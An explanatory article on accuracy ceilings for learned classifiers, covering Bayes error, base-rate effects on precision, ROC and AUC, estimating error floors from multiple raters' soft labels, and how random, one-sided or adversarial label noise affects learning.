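# Accuracy ceilings for learned classifiers under label noise and adversarial adaptation

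## What does it mean for a classifier to have an accuracy ceiling?

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program, that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and wanted mail, or card payments into fraudulent and honest. In a learned classifier, the rule comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Accuracy is the share of cases the classifier sorts correctly. As developers add data or enlarge the model, accuracy usually climbs quickly at first, then more slowly, and often stops well short of 100%.

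An accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on a specified task with specified inputs. A plateau is a level at which measured accuracy has stopped rising. It may be at the ceiling or far below it, and an engineer cannot tell which from the flat part of a graph.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Developers train a classifier on examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer that somebody has attached to it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model makes few mistakes on those examples. Because a model can memorise its training examples and still fail on everything else, the developers also test it on fresh examples. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) splits the error on new cases into the error on the training examples plus a "generalization gap", the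 difference between the two. The usual theory of that gap assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

A classifier can have an accuracy ceiling even when nothing has to be learned. The textbook's example is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. If we knew how many males and females in the population had each number of rings, the best rule would be to guess the more common sex for each number. In the textbook's data, which Hardt and Recht adjusted slightly to get a clean cutoff, that means guessing "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. This rule still makes many mistakes because the two sexes are nearly equal in number at most ring counts, but no rule that uses only ring counts can be more accurate. Adding shell length would create a different task with its own ceiling, which could not be lower because a rule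 can ignore the extra measurement.

Most classifiers produce a score before a decision, and a person picks the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Live facial recognition software, for example, compares each face that passes a camera with a watchlist and computes a similarity between 0 and 1. According to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, some police systems disregard anything below 0.6. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of the London force's camera deployments, lists a stricter threshold of 0.64 for early January. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed.

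### Counting the errors

The table describes an invented detector that has scored 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are targets (the cases it is meant to find) and 99,000 are innocent. The first three columns show where the scores fell. The other four show what happens if the operator sets the threshold at the bottom of that row's band.

| Score | Targets | Innocent cases | Targets caught | False positive rate | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
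|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 800 | 99 | 80% | 0.1% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 190 | 891 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 99.0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 8,910 | 100% | 10% | 9% | 90.1% |
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 89,100 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags 990 of the 1,000 targets, so its false negative rate, the share of targets it misses, is 1%. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 innocent cases, so its false positive rate is 1%. It classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 cases correctly, an accuracy of 99%.

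Yet half of the classifier's 1,980 flags are wrong, and a rule that never flags anything would also be 99% accurate, because it would be right about all 99,000 innocent cases. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, explain that accuracy is untrustworthy when one class is much larger than the other because a rule that always picks the larger class can have an error rate near zero without having learned anything.

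The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of targets caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. For the invented detector, it passes through 80% caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99% at 1%, and 100% at 10%. This curve also has a ceiling, which is set by the ratio of an input's probability among targets to its probability among innocent cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result that a threshold on this ratio catches the most targets possible at a given false positive rate. No classifier's curve can therefore rise above the one this ratio traces.

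AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a random target scores above a random innocent case, with ties counting half. A coin-flipping detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The counts in the table give an AUC of 0.998, treating scores in the same band as ties, even though half of the detector's flags are wrong at one reasonable threshold. The textbook gives an example of two ROC curves with the same AUC where, if the false positive rate can be at most 10%, one detector catches up to 80% of targets and the other only 50%.

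### Why rare targets spoil good detectors

What ruins half the flags is the base rate, the share of all cases that are targets. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the share of targets caught and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right, known as precision, is then

π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

At a base rate π of 1%, the detector with its threshold at 0.6 correctly flags 0.01 × 0.99 of all cases and wrongly flags 0.99 × 0.01. These amounts are equal, so only half of the flags are correct. The ROC curve and AUC don't depend on π, so they can't show this problem.

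When targets are very rare, a classifier's false positive rate matters far more than its detection rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that detects network intrusions. A small installation might log a million records a day and suffer two intrusions, each leaving a trace in about ten records. If the software caught every one of those records and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would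 be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon stop looking at the alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that the traffic figures were assumptions, but the false positive rate would still matter more if they changed a good deal.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. By POST's count, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a trial at busy London railway stations and had one false alert, also a rate of about 0.0003%. But it had no correct alerts, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the scans. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, that many faces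 would have produced more than 200. The most likely explanation is that fewer wanted people walked past the station cameras, since the Metropolitan Police sends its cameras to areas with more crime. This isn't certain, because the alert counts don't include wanted people whom either system missed.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reviews screening studies, including a Swedish trial in which about 40,000 women had their mammograms read with AI support. The false positive rate was 1.5%, and according to the review, 28.3% of the women recalled turned out to have cancer, so most recalls were false alarms. Screening programmes accept this because a recall leads to further examination, while a missed tumour can be fatal. A university could not accept so many false alarms if it accused students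 of cheating on the basis of a flag.

### What can hold accuracy down

Sometimes the classes overlap in the information available to the classifier. For example, two patients have the same temperature and the same cough, but one has influenza and the other has a cold. A classifier that receives only the temperature and the cough has to give both patients the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. The error of the best possible rule is called the Bayes error. More training data or a larger model will not reduce it, but including the result of a throat swab will, because that gives the classifier more information about each patient.

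Wrong labels in the training data are a separate problem. For example, someone tired of a newsletter they signed up for might report it as spam, and the mail provider's filter then trains on that report as a correct label. Here the inputs may be adequate, and what needs fixing is the labels or how the training algorithm treats them. The harm from label noise depends on its pattern as well as its amount.

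Wrong labels in the test set can also lower a classifier's measured accuracy, even when the classifier makes no mistakes. If a teacher's answer key has three misprints in a hundred questions, a pupil who knows every answer scores 97. Correcting the key would raise that score, but more study would not. A pupil who scores 100 against the uncorrected key has probably seen it. Similarly, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that a test score near or above the best achievable one may be a sign that the model was trained on the test itself.

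Opponents who adapt can also limit a classifier's accuracy. When a bank's software flags large electronics purchases on stolen cards, thieves who notice this buy gift cards in small amounts at supermarkets instead. Their response to the classifier breaks the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Accuracy measured last spring may therefore not hold now, and better labels for the old purchases would do little to help. The accuracy the bank can achieve depends on how much thieves can change their behaviour and still make money, so useful countermeasures make such changes less profitable.

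All four can hold measured accuracy down for a long time. A model that is too small, otherwise unsuited to the task, or trained on too few examples often looks the same, but it has not reached a ceiling. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained speech recognisers of several sizes on growing amounts of recorded speech. A model with 1.7 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours, and one with 87 million went on improving well beyond that. A team with only the smallest model would have seen its error rate flatten and might have thought the task itself set the limit.

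The shape of the curve would not have corrected them. In translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues found that the error of a model of fixed size follows

error ≈ α × m^β + γ,

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, β is negative, so that the first term shrinks as data accumulates, and γ is the error left over once the model has exhausted its capacity. A true floor set by overlapping classes would add a constant of just the same kind. In artificial data an experimenter can vary the two separately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) did so with two crescent-shaped clouds of points, pushing the clouds into each other to make the task harder and swapping a simple model for a small neural network. The more flexible model came closer to ideal performance, whereas the noise took away accuracy that could not be recovered. Real data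 comes with no such controls.

Misjudging whether a classifier has reached its accuracy ceiling costs money in either direction. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) warns of an "impossible search" for a classifier more accurate than the problem permits, and Ushio and colleagues point out that such a search now uses a great deal of computing power. The opposite mistake is to stop when a larger model would have been more accurate. Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing the model with people who have the same data. If the people do better, the model has room to improve. A model that matches them has not necessarily reached its ceiling, because both may be missing the same clues.

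Direct estimates of the ceiling can disagree badly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examined one classifier that assigns emotions to texts, on a scale where a value near 1 means the classifier has reached its ceiling. One estimator gave 0.38, while two others gave values between 0.90 and 1.03 from the same errors.

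## What is the lowest error any classifier could reach on a fixed task, and can it be measured?

The lowest error any classifier could reach on a fixed task is called the Bayes error. It is the error rate of the Bayes classifier, which picks the most common class for each input. For example, when guessing an abalone's sex from its rings, it picks the more common sex for each ring count. Anyone who knows the underlying probabilities can calculate the Bayes error exactly. Nobody knows them for real data, so the Bayes error has to be estimated, and some estimates have been higher than the error of a model that already existed.

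With two classes, 0 and 1, write η(x) for the share of cases with input x that belong to class 1. Suppose 70% of the emails that contain a certain set of words are spam. A filter that sees only those words and blocks such emails will be wrong about 30% of them. A filter that lets them through will be wrong about 70%, and one that tosses a coin will be wrong about half. The lowest error available on any input is therefore the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), and the lowest error overall is the average of that quantity:

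Bayes error = average over x of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

No rule can have a lower average error than this, because its error would have to be below the minimum on at least one input. If a rule disagrees with the Bayes classifier on an input x, its error there is higher by |2η(x) − 1|, which is 40 percentage points for the emails in the example.

### Two overlapping bell curves

When the two classes are equally common, the Bayes error depends only on how much they overlap. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the probability of input x within each class. Input x then accounts for p₀(x)/2 of all cases from class 0 and p₁(x)/2 from class 1. The Bayes classifier gets the larger part right and the smaller part wrong, so

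Bayes error = ½ × Σ min(p₀(x), p₁(x)).

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them. Since p₀ and p₁ each add up to 1, the formula becomes

Bayes error = (1 − TV) ÷ 2, where TV = ½ × Σ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)|.

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rule is no better than a coin toss when the distributions are identical (TV = 0) and has zero error when they never overlap (TV = 1). TV is also the largest difference any detector can achieve between its true positive rate and its false positive rate.

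Suppose a spam filter measures one feature of each message. The feature follows a bell curve with mean −1 among wanted messages and +1 among spam, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The curves cross at zero, so the best rule calls everything above zero spam. It errs when a message falls more than one standard deviation from its own mean toward the other class, which happens 15.9% of the time in either class. The total variation distance between the curves is 0.683, and (1 − 0.683) ÷ 2 gives the same 15.9%. If spammers moved their curve's mean from +1 to 0, the lowest possible error would rise to 30.9%.

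If the filter also measures a second feature that is just as informative and independent of the first within each class, the error floor falls from 15.9% to 7.9%. The best rule adds the two measurements and again checks whether the total is above zero. The total has a mean of −2 or +2, but its standard deviation is only √2 because independent fluctuations partly cancel, so zero is 1.41 standard deviations from each mean. With four such features, the floor would be 2.3%. A second feature that merely duplicated the first would leave the floor at 15.9%, and one with a correlation of 0.5 to the first would lower it to 12.4%.

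The Bayes error, which researchers often call "irreducible", is irreducible only while the inputs and the labelling stay the same. Gala's *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* lists extra inputs, a less noisy sensor and more careful annotators as ways to reduce it. More careful annotators do so by changing the labels that the classifier has to match.

### What a nearest neighbour reveals

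Most datasets contain each input once, with a single label of 0 or 1. Using that label in place of η(x) in the formula would give a minimum of zero for every input and make perfect accuracy appear possible. The calculation requires at least a second label for the same input.

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, got one from the most similar training example. Their rule gives each new case the label of its nearest neighbour. As the training set grows, the neighbour becomes almost identical to the new case, and its label behaves like a second independent draw with the same η. The rule errs when the two draws differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η). This is never more than twice the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging over all inputs gives, for unlimited training data,

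Bayes error ≤ nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error).

Cover and Hart's proof of their inequality required some conditions on the distribution of the data. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that the inequality holds without them.

The inequality also gives a range for the Bayes error when only the nearest-neighbour rule's error is known. In the task with one bell-shaped feature, that error approaches 22.5%, so the Bayes error is at most 22.5% and, from the right-hand inequality, at least 12.9%. The true value of 15.9% lies inside this range, but the range is wide and assumes unlimited data. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so even in a large collection the nearest example may be too far away for the range to be reliable.

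*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) notes that the Bayes error generally can't be computed from a single dataset, and proposes a different quantity that can. It treats inputs within a chosen distance of each other as possibly the same input, collects the labels found there, and derives an interval for the best accuracy on a dataset enlarged in this way. The result needs no assumption about how the data arose, but the interval depends on the chosen distance measure and thresholds.

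### Asking several people about the same item

A more direct way to get further opinions is to have several people label each item. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the share of raters who choose each class as an estimate of that class's probability. Such a share is a soft label, as opposed to a hard label of 0 or 1. The estimated Bayes error is the average of each item's smaller share. Here is the calculation for five invented photographs, with ten raters deciding whether each shows an animal.

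| Photograph | Raters who chose "animal" | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| E | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The smaller shares add up to 0.7, and dividing by five gives an estimated floor of 14%. The method needs neither a trained model nor the photographs, so a hospital could supply its doctors' judgements without releasing patient records. If the soft labels were exact, 10,000 items would put the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true floor with 95% probability.

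When only a few raters label each item, the estimated floor is too low on average, because the formula uses the smaller share of the vote whichever label chance favors. Suppose a photograph is so unclear that people split evenly over it, so its true contribution to the floor is 0.5. Two raters will agree half the time, giving a smaller share of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5, for an average of 0.25. The average rises to 0.38 with ten raters and 0.44 with fifty.

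In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama worked out how large this bias can be and proved that it is never upward. It shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of raters, for items on which one class clearly dominates, but only as 1/√m near an even split. They tested the result on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 10,000 test images and about 50 raters for each. The earlier guarantee from Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5, while the new guarantee limits the bias to 0.00276.

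That comparison makes the new result look slightly better than it is. It assumes that the true floor is at most 0.0005, the error of the best model. Even without the new formula, an estimate that can't be negative could be at most 0.0005 below such a floor. The new formula is more useful on harder tasks. If the best model errs 10% of the time and each item has 50 raters, the formula limits the bias to about 6.6 percentage points.

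On CIFAR-10, the estimated minimum error was too high rather than too low. Ishida and colleagues divided the dataset's ten classes into two groups in four different ways, and each time a Vision Transformer had a lower error than the estimated minimum. They first suspected that the model had in effect been trained on the test set, so they replaced test images that duplicated training images, then tried a newly collected test set. The model's error rose but stayed below the estimated minimum.

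The model's error on CIFAR-10 fell below the estimated floor because the test labels and the soft labels came from different sources. The dataset's creators found photographs by searching for the name of each class, then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The raters whose votes supplied the soft labels saw only the shrunken versions and had to choose among ten classes. They were often unsure about pictures that had a definite label from the start. When Ishida and colleagues instead drew the test labels at random from the raters' votes, the model's error was equal to the estimated floor or slightly above it. The votes therefore measured how well people could identify the shrunken pictures, which the model did better than the raters.

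They also collected votes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. The estimated floor was 3.5% and an ordinary neural network's error was 3.9%, which left a little room for improvement. In a third application, they estimated the floor for predicting acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from the reviewers' scores alone. It ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. These figures describe how often a borderline score leaves the decision open, not whether the conference accepted the right papers.

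### Correcting the soft labels

If raters are systematically too hesitant, as they were with the shrunken photographs, more raters won't help, but calibration might. Probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the items given a probability of 70% belong to the class. But *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* gives an example in which perfect calibration produces a useless estimate. Two equally common classes never overlap, and every item gets a probability of 0.5. Half the items belong to each class, so the probabilities are calibrated, but the estimated floor is 50% when the true floor is zero.

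The estimate also needs information about which items are more likely than others to belong to the class. The three researchers use isotonic calibration, which keeps the raters' ranking but discards their numbers. It sorts the items by soft label, then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from the items' hard labels. Suppose six items have soft labels of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their hard labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth hard labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, giving probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This lowers the estimated error floor from 35% to 17%.

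Six items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama proved that the method converges on the lowest possible error as the number of items grows, provided the raters rank the items correctly. The guaranteed margin of error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it can take eight times as many. The ranking condition is restrictive. If raters split evenly on two photographs that a good model can identify with confidence, the votes have lost information that the photographs contain, and recalibrating the votes cannot recover it.

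One experiment used 10,000 artificial points in two clouds arranged like the two-feature spam example, except that one class made up 60% of the points. The lowest possible error was about 7.7%. Soft labels deliberately set too close to 50% led to a severe overestimate, and calibration brought the estimate much closer to the true value. Calibration also removed most of the overestimate on CIFAR-10.

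The lowest possible error on real data is unknown, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021), Renggli and colleagues added a known amount of label noise and checked whether the estimates rose as they should. If the best known model for a two-class task has a 4% error rate, the lowest possible error is between 0 and 4%. Replacing a random 40% of the labels with coin tosses raises that range to between 20% and 22.4%, so an estimator that then gives 15% is wrong. When Ushio and colleagues applied this test, isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of their datasets. Beta calibration, another standard method, did about eight times worse on CIFAR-10 and more than thirty times worse on Fashion-MNIST.

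### Floors for rare targets

Like accuracy, the Bayes error can make a task look easy when targets are rare. Suppose that only 1% of messages are spam in the task with one bell-shaped feature. The most accurate rule then flags a message only if the feature exceeds 2.3. Its error rate, which is the Bayes error, is 0.95%, compared with 1% for a rule that flags nothing, but it misses 90% of the spam.

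In September 2026 Ushio and colleagues extended the soft-label method to two measures that don't have this problem. The balanced error rate is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Writing θ for the base rate, its lowest possible value is

the average over x of ½ × min(η(x) ÷ θ, (1 − η(x)) ÷ (1 − θ)).

Dividing by the base rates cancels the effect of rarity, and the result equals (1 − TV) ÷ 2 for any base rate. In the spam example it is 15.9% whether spam makes up half the mail or 1% of it. For AUC, which compares a random target with a random innocent case, they use pairs of items. With soft labels η and η′ for the two items in a pair, the highest possible AUC is

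1 − (average over pairs of min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))) ÷ (2θ(1 − θ)).

In a pair with one target and one innocent case, either could be the target, and the two products are the probabilities of these two possibilities. The best detector ranks the more likely target higher, so the smaller product measures how often it is wrong. The highest possible AUC is 0.921 with one bell-shaped feature and 0.977 with two.

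Rare targets still make these floors harder to estimate. With exact soft labels and a known base rate, the guaranteed margin of error for AUC is about five times wider at a base rate of 1% than at 50%. If the soft labels also need correcting, the guarantee for the balanced error becomes fifty times weaker. In artificial data with a base rate of 20%, estimates from corrected soft labels were close to the true values, but estimates from uncorrected labels were far off.

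### Three opinions about an emotion

Few datasets have fifty raters per item. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with emotions, averages 3.4. Keito Inoshita's *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* reports a classifier error of 38.8% on this dataset, with the emotions grouped into seven categories. The estimated lowest possible error was 25.8% when computed from raw vote shares, but 39.1% with an estimator designed to correct for small samples. The classifier could therefore improve by 13 percentage points according to the first estimate, but not at all according to the second.

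Estimates of the error floor from three people's raw vote shares are biased downward, for the same reason as in the example of the unclear photograph. Correcting the bias requires guessing how people who never saw a comment would have voted, and different reasonable guesses give different floors. Inoshita therefore accepted a conclusion only if it held under the least favourable estimator. Even under that estimator, at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable, given these annotators and categories.

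The share of error that looks unavoidable can also depend on the classifier. With the floor and the estimator held fixed, this share ranged from 73% to 101% across five models. A larger network had almost the same error as three smaller ones, which suggests that they are all close to a limit. But the only general-purpose language model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so we can't tell from these results how current models would do.

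### Ambiguity or carelessness

All these estimates treat disagreement as evidence that an item is ambiguous. People also disagree because some of them are tired, rushed or confused by the instructions. The usual statistics for agreement don't separate the two. Cohen's kappa, for example, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two moderators who each mark 10% of comments as abusive would agree on 82% of comments by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.44. κ would be the same whether they held different views of what counts as abuse or one of them had stopped reading the comments. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, criticises kappa and similar measures for this reason.

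Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish carelessness from real disagreement, because careless raters often change their answers while people with a settled view repeat them. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues built a method on this idea, called disagreement deconvolution. It estimates each rater's stable opinion and compares the classifier with those individual opinions instead of a majority vote. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), they applied it to three social computing and two classic machine-learning tasks, and it could drastically reduce the reported performance.

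Labels set by majority vote omit the minority's answers. Suppose that for every comment, six out of ten raters firmly hold one view and four firmly hold the other. A classifier that always sides with the majority scores 100% against the majority's labels and 60% against those of a randomly chosen rater. The lowest possible error is therefore zero for predicting the majority's label and 40% for predicting an individual's, so an estimate of it means little unless we specify whose answer counts as correct.

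Inoshita used a simpler form of the correction, which assumes that each annotator usually gives a considered answer and otherwise answers at random. It estimates the rate of random answers from the pattern of votes across many items. The estimated average rate was 26% for a dataset about irony and 15% for one about offensive language. Before the correction, irony looked more ambiguous. Afterwards, the most cautious estimates of the floor were almost equal, at 13.9% and 13.7%, so noise accounted for much of the apparent difference. With so few raters per item, though, the method can't fully separate noise from the effects of a small sample.

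Agreement between annotators can also be misleading. Gala quotes Aroyo and Welty's argument that very detailed instructions remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force annotators into choices they may not believe in. Gala also gives examples of problems caused by the class list itself. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which even the most careful annotator would struggle to tell apart. Merging the two classes would lower the error floor at once, whereas checking individual labels for mistakes wouldn't solve the problem.

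### Declining to answer

A classifier that may decline to answer can have an error rate below the Bayes error on the cases it does answer. Chow described the best way to do this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The classifier answers only when the probability of the most likely class is above a threshold, and passes every other case to a person or a further test. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining, the threshold should be 90%, because below that the average penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for declining.

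With the single bell-shaped feature and equally common classes, a threshold of 90% means answering only when the feature is above 1.1 or below −1.1. The filter then declines 52% of messages and errs on 3.7% of the rest, compared with 15.9% if it answered every time. Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rate of declining. When the threshold is lowered slightly from 90%, each newly accepted case has a 10% chance of being wrong. Adding up these chances as the threshold falls gives the total error. At a threshold of 50%, the filter answers every message and the total is the Bayes error.

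All of this assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule is no longer optimal, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (October 2025), Rabanser and Papernot analyse why real classifiers gain less accuracy than they might from declining to answer some cases. They compare each classifier with an ideal version that gives the same answers but declines the wrong ones first. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the ideal version could answer 80% of cases without a mistake. If it had to answer 90%, it would include some wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%.

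They divide the shortfall from this ideal into five parts. The first is the Bayes error among the accepted cases, and the second is the model's failure to match the Bayes classifier on them. The third is poor ranking, where the model is more confident about some of its wrong answers than about some of its right ones. The last two are chance variation in a limited test sample and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. The spam filter with a 90% threshold has only the first part, Bayes error. It is 84.1% accurate overall, so the ideal would make no errors when answering 48% of messages. Chow's rule errs on 3.7% of the messages it answers, because some spam looks exactly like wanted mail and no measure of confidence can tell the two apart.

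Calibration does little for the ranking problem. Isotonic calibration, for example, keeps the order of the scores, so the classifier accepts the same cases as before, apart from ties. Keeping the order makes the method useful for estimating the Bayes error, where only the sizes of the probabilities need fixing. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common calibration method, made a network's probabilities more realistic but hardly changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, since the networks tended to disagree on the cases they got wrong.

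The shortfall grew when the test data differed from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on blurred and other corrupted photographs, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training examples. In both cases the classifiers were confident about many of their wrong answers, so declining to answer when confidence was low removed fewer errors.

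## Do wrong labels in the training data limit what a classifier can learn?

Whether wrong training labels limit what a classifier can learn depends on how the mistakes arise. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, a learner can still find the best rule, but it needs more examples. If an opponent can insert even a small share of false examples, no amount of data is enough for some tasks. With other kinds of noise, the best rule can be identified in principle, but perhaps not in a practical amount of computing time. Error rates below are measured against the correct answers unless noted otherwise.

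### Random flips

In the simplest model, random classification noise, each label is flipped independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. (In this section, η is the noise rate, as is conventional, and no longer the share of cases in class 1.) Angluin and Laird proposed the model in 1988, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out its main results.

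A classifier disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong. If e is the classifier's true error, these have probabilities (1 − η)e and η(1 − e), which add up to

disagreement with noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

Suppose two spam filters have true error rates of 10% and 20%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the filters will disagree with 26% and 32% of the labels on average. Both measured error rates are too high, but the ranking is still correct. This holds for any number of classifiers, so the one with the fewest expected disagreements also has the lowest true error.

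Learning from noisy labels takes more data. The noise has shrunk the gap between the two filters from 10 percentage points to 6, so it is harder to distinguish from chance variation in the sample. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. At a noise rate of η, the gap is 1 − 2η times as wide, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

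Diochnos proves a guarantee of this form for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements from a finite list that includes a perfect rule. To have a true error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 × ln(2 × number of rules ÷ δ) ÷ (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

examples. With 1,000 rules and both ε and δ set at 5%, this comes to about 8,500 examples when there is almost no noise, 23,500 at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. Fewer may do, since Laird proved a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

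A perfect rule disagrees with the noisy labels at exactly the noise rate η, so if such a rule exists, the lowest disagreement rate any rule can reach is η. When the classes overlap, the lowest rate depends on both the overlap and the noise. In the earlier spam task with one bell-shaped feature, the best rule has an error of 15.9%. With 20% of the labels flipped, it disagrees with 29.5% of all the labels. A developer who sees only the 29.5% can't tell how much of it comes from overlap and how much from bad labels.

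An opponent who chooses which labels to flip does no more damage than random flipping, as long as the examples open to flipping are picked at random. Suppose the opponent has access to a random 20% of the labels and may flip any of them. Sloan proved that the guarantee above still holds. Any choice of flips is equivalent to flipping all the available labels and then changing some back. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's count and at most one from any other rule's count, so the perfect rule's lead cannot shrink.

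The protection disappears if the opponent can also choose which examples to mislabel, an attack known as poisoning, which spam filters have faced in practice. If a group of similar messages makes up 10% of the mail, flipping just over half of its labels, or just over 5% of all labels, can make a learner that follows the majority get the whole group wrong. Diochnos gives a proof along these lines. If the examples were instead selected at random, the opponent could flip only about 5% of the labels in any group, far short of a majority.

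### One-sided flips

Often the mistakes run mostly in one direction. Suppose that users fail to report 40% of spam and the mail provider records every unreported message as wanted. Write ρ₁ for the chance that spam is recorded as wanted, and ρ₀ for the chance that a wanted message is recorded as spam. If these chances don't depend on anything else about the message, then among messages with the same input,

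recorded share of spam = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true share of spam.

This is the two-class case of a relation in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026). In the example, the recorded share is 0.6 times the true share, so a filter that blocks messages when the recorded share exceeds 50% blocks them only when the true share exceeds 83%. In the task with one bell-shaped feature and equally common classes, this moves the threshold from 0 to 0.8. The filter then misses 42% of spam instead of 16%, and its overall error rises from 15.9% to 22.9%. With more data of the same kind, the filter would only learn the wrong threshold more precisely. If users reported less than half of the spam, the recorded share would never reach 50%, and the filter that best matched the records would block nothing.

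A provider that knows the rate of unreported spam can correct for it simply by blocking messages when the recorded share exceeds 30%, which corresponds to a true share of 50%. The noise changes the threshold but not the order of the messages, because the recorded share always rises with the true share when ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1.

This is why AUC and the balanced error rate cope better with one-sided noise than accuracy does. Let α be the share of recorded spam that is really wanted mail, and γ the share of recorded wanted mail that is really spam. A pair with one message from each recorded class contains the right classes in the right order with probability (1 − α)(1 − γ) and in the wrong order with probability αγ. Otherwise both messages belong to the same true class and their ranking is a coin toss. Working this through gives

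noisy AUC = ½ + (1 − α − γ) × (true AUC − ½),

and a similar calculation gives

noisy balanced error = (α + γ) ÷ 2 + (1 − α − γ) × true balanced error.

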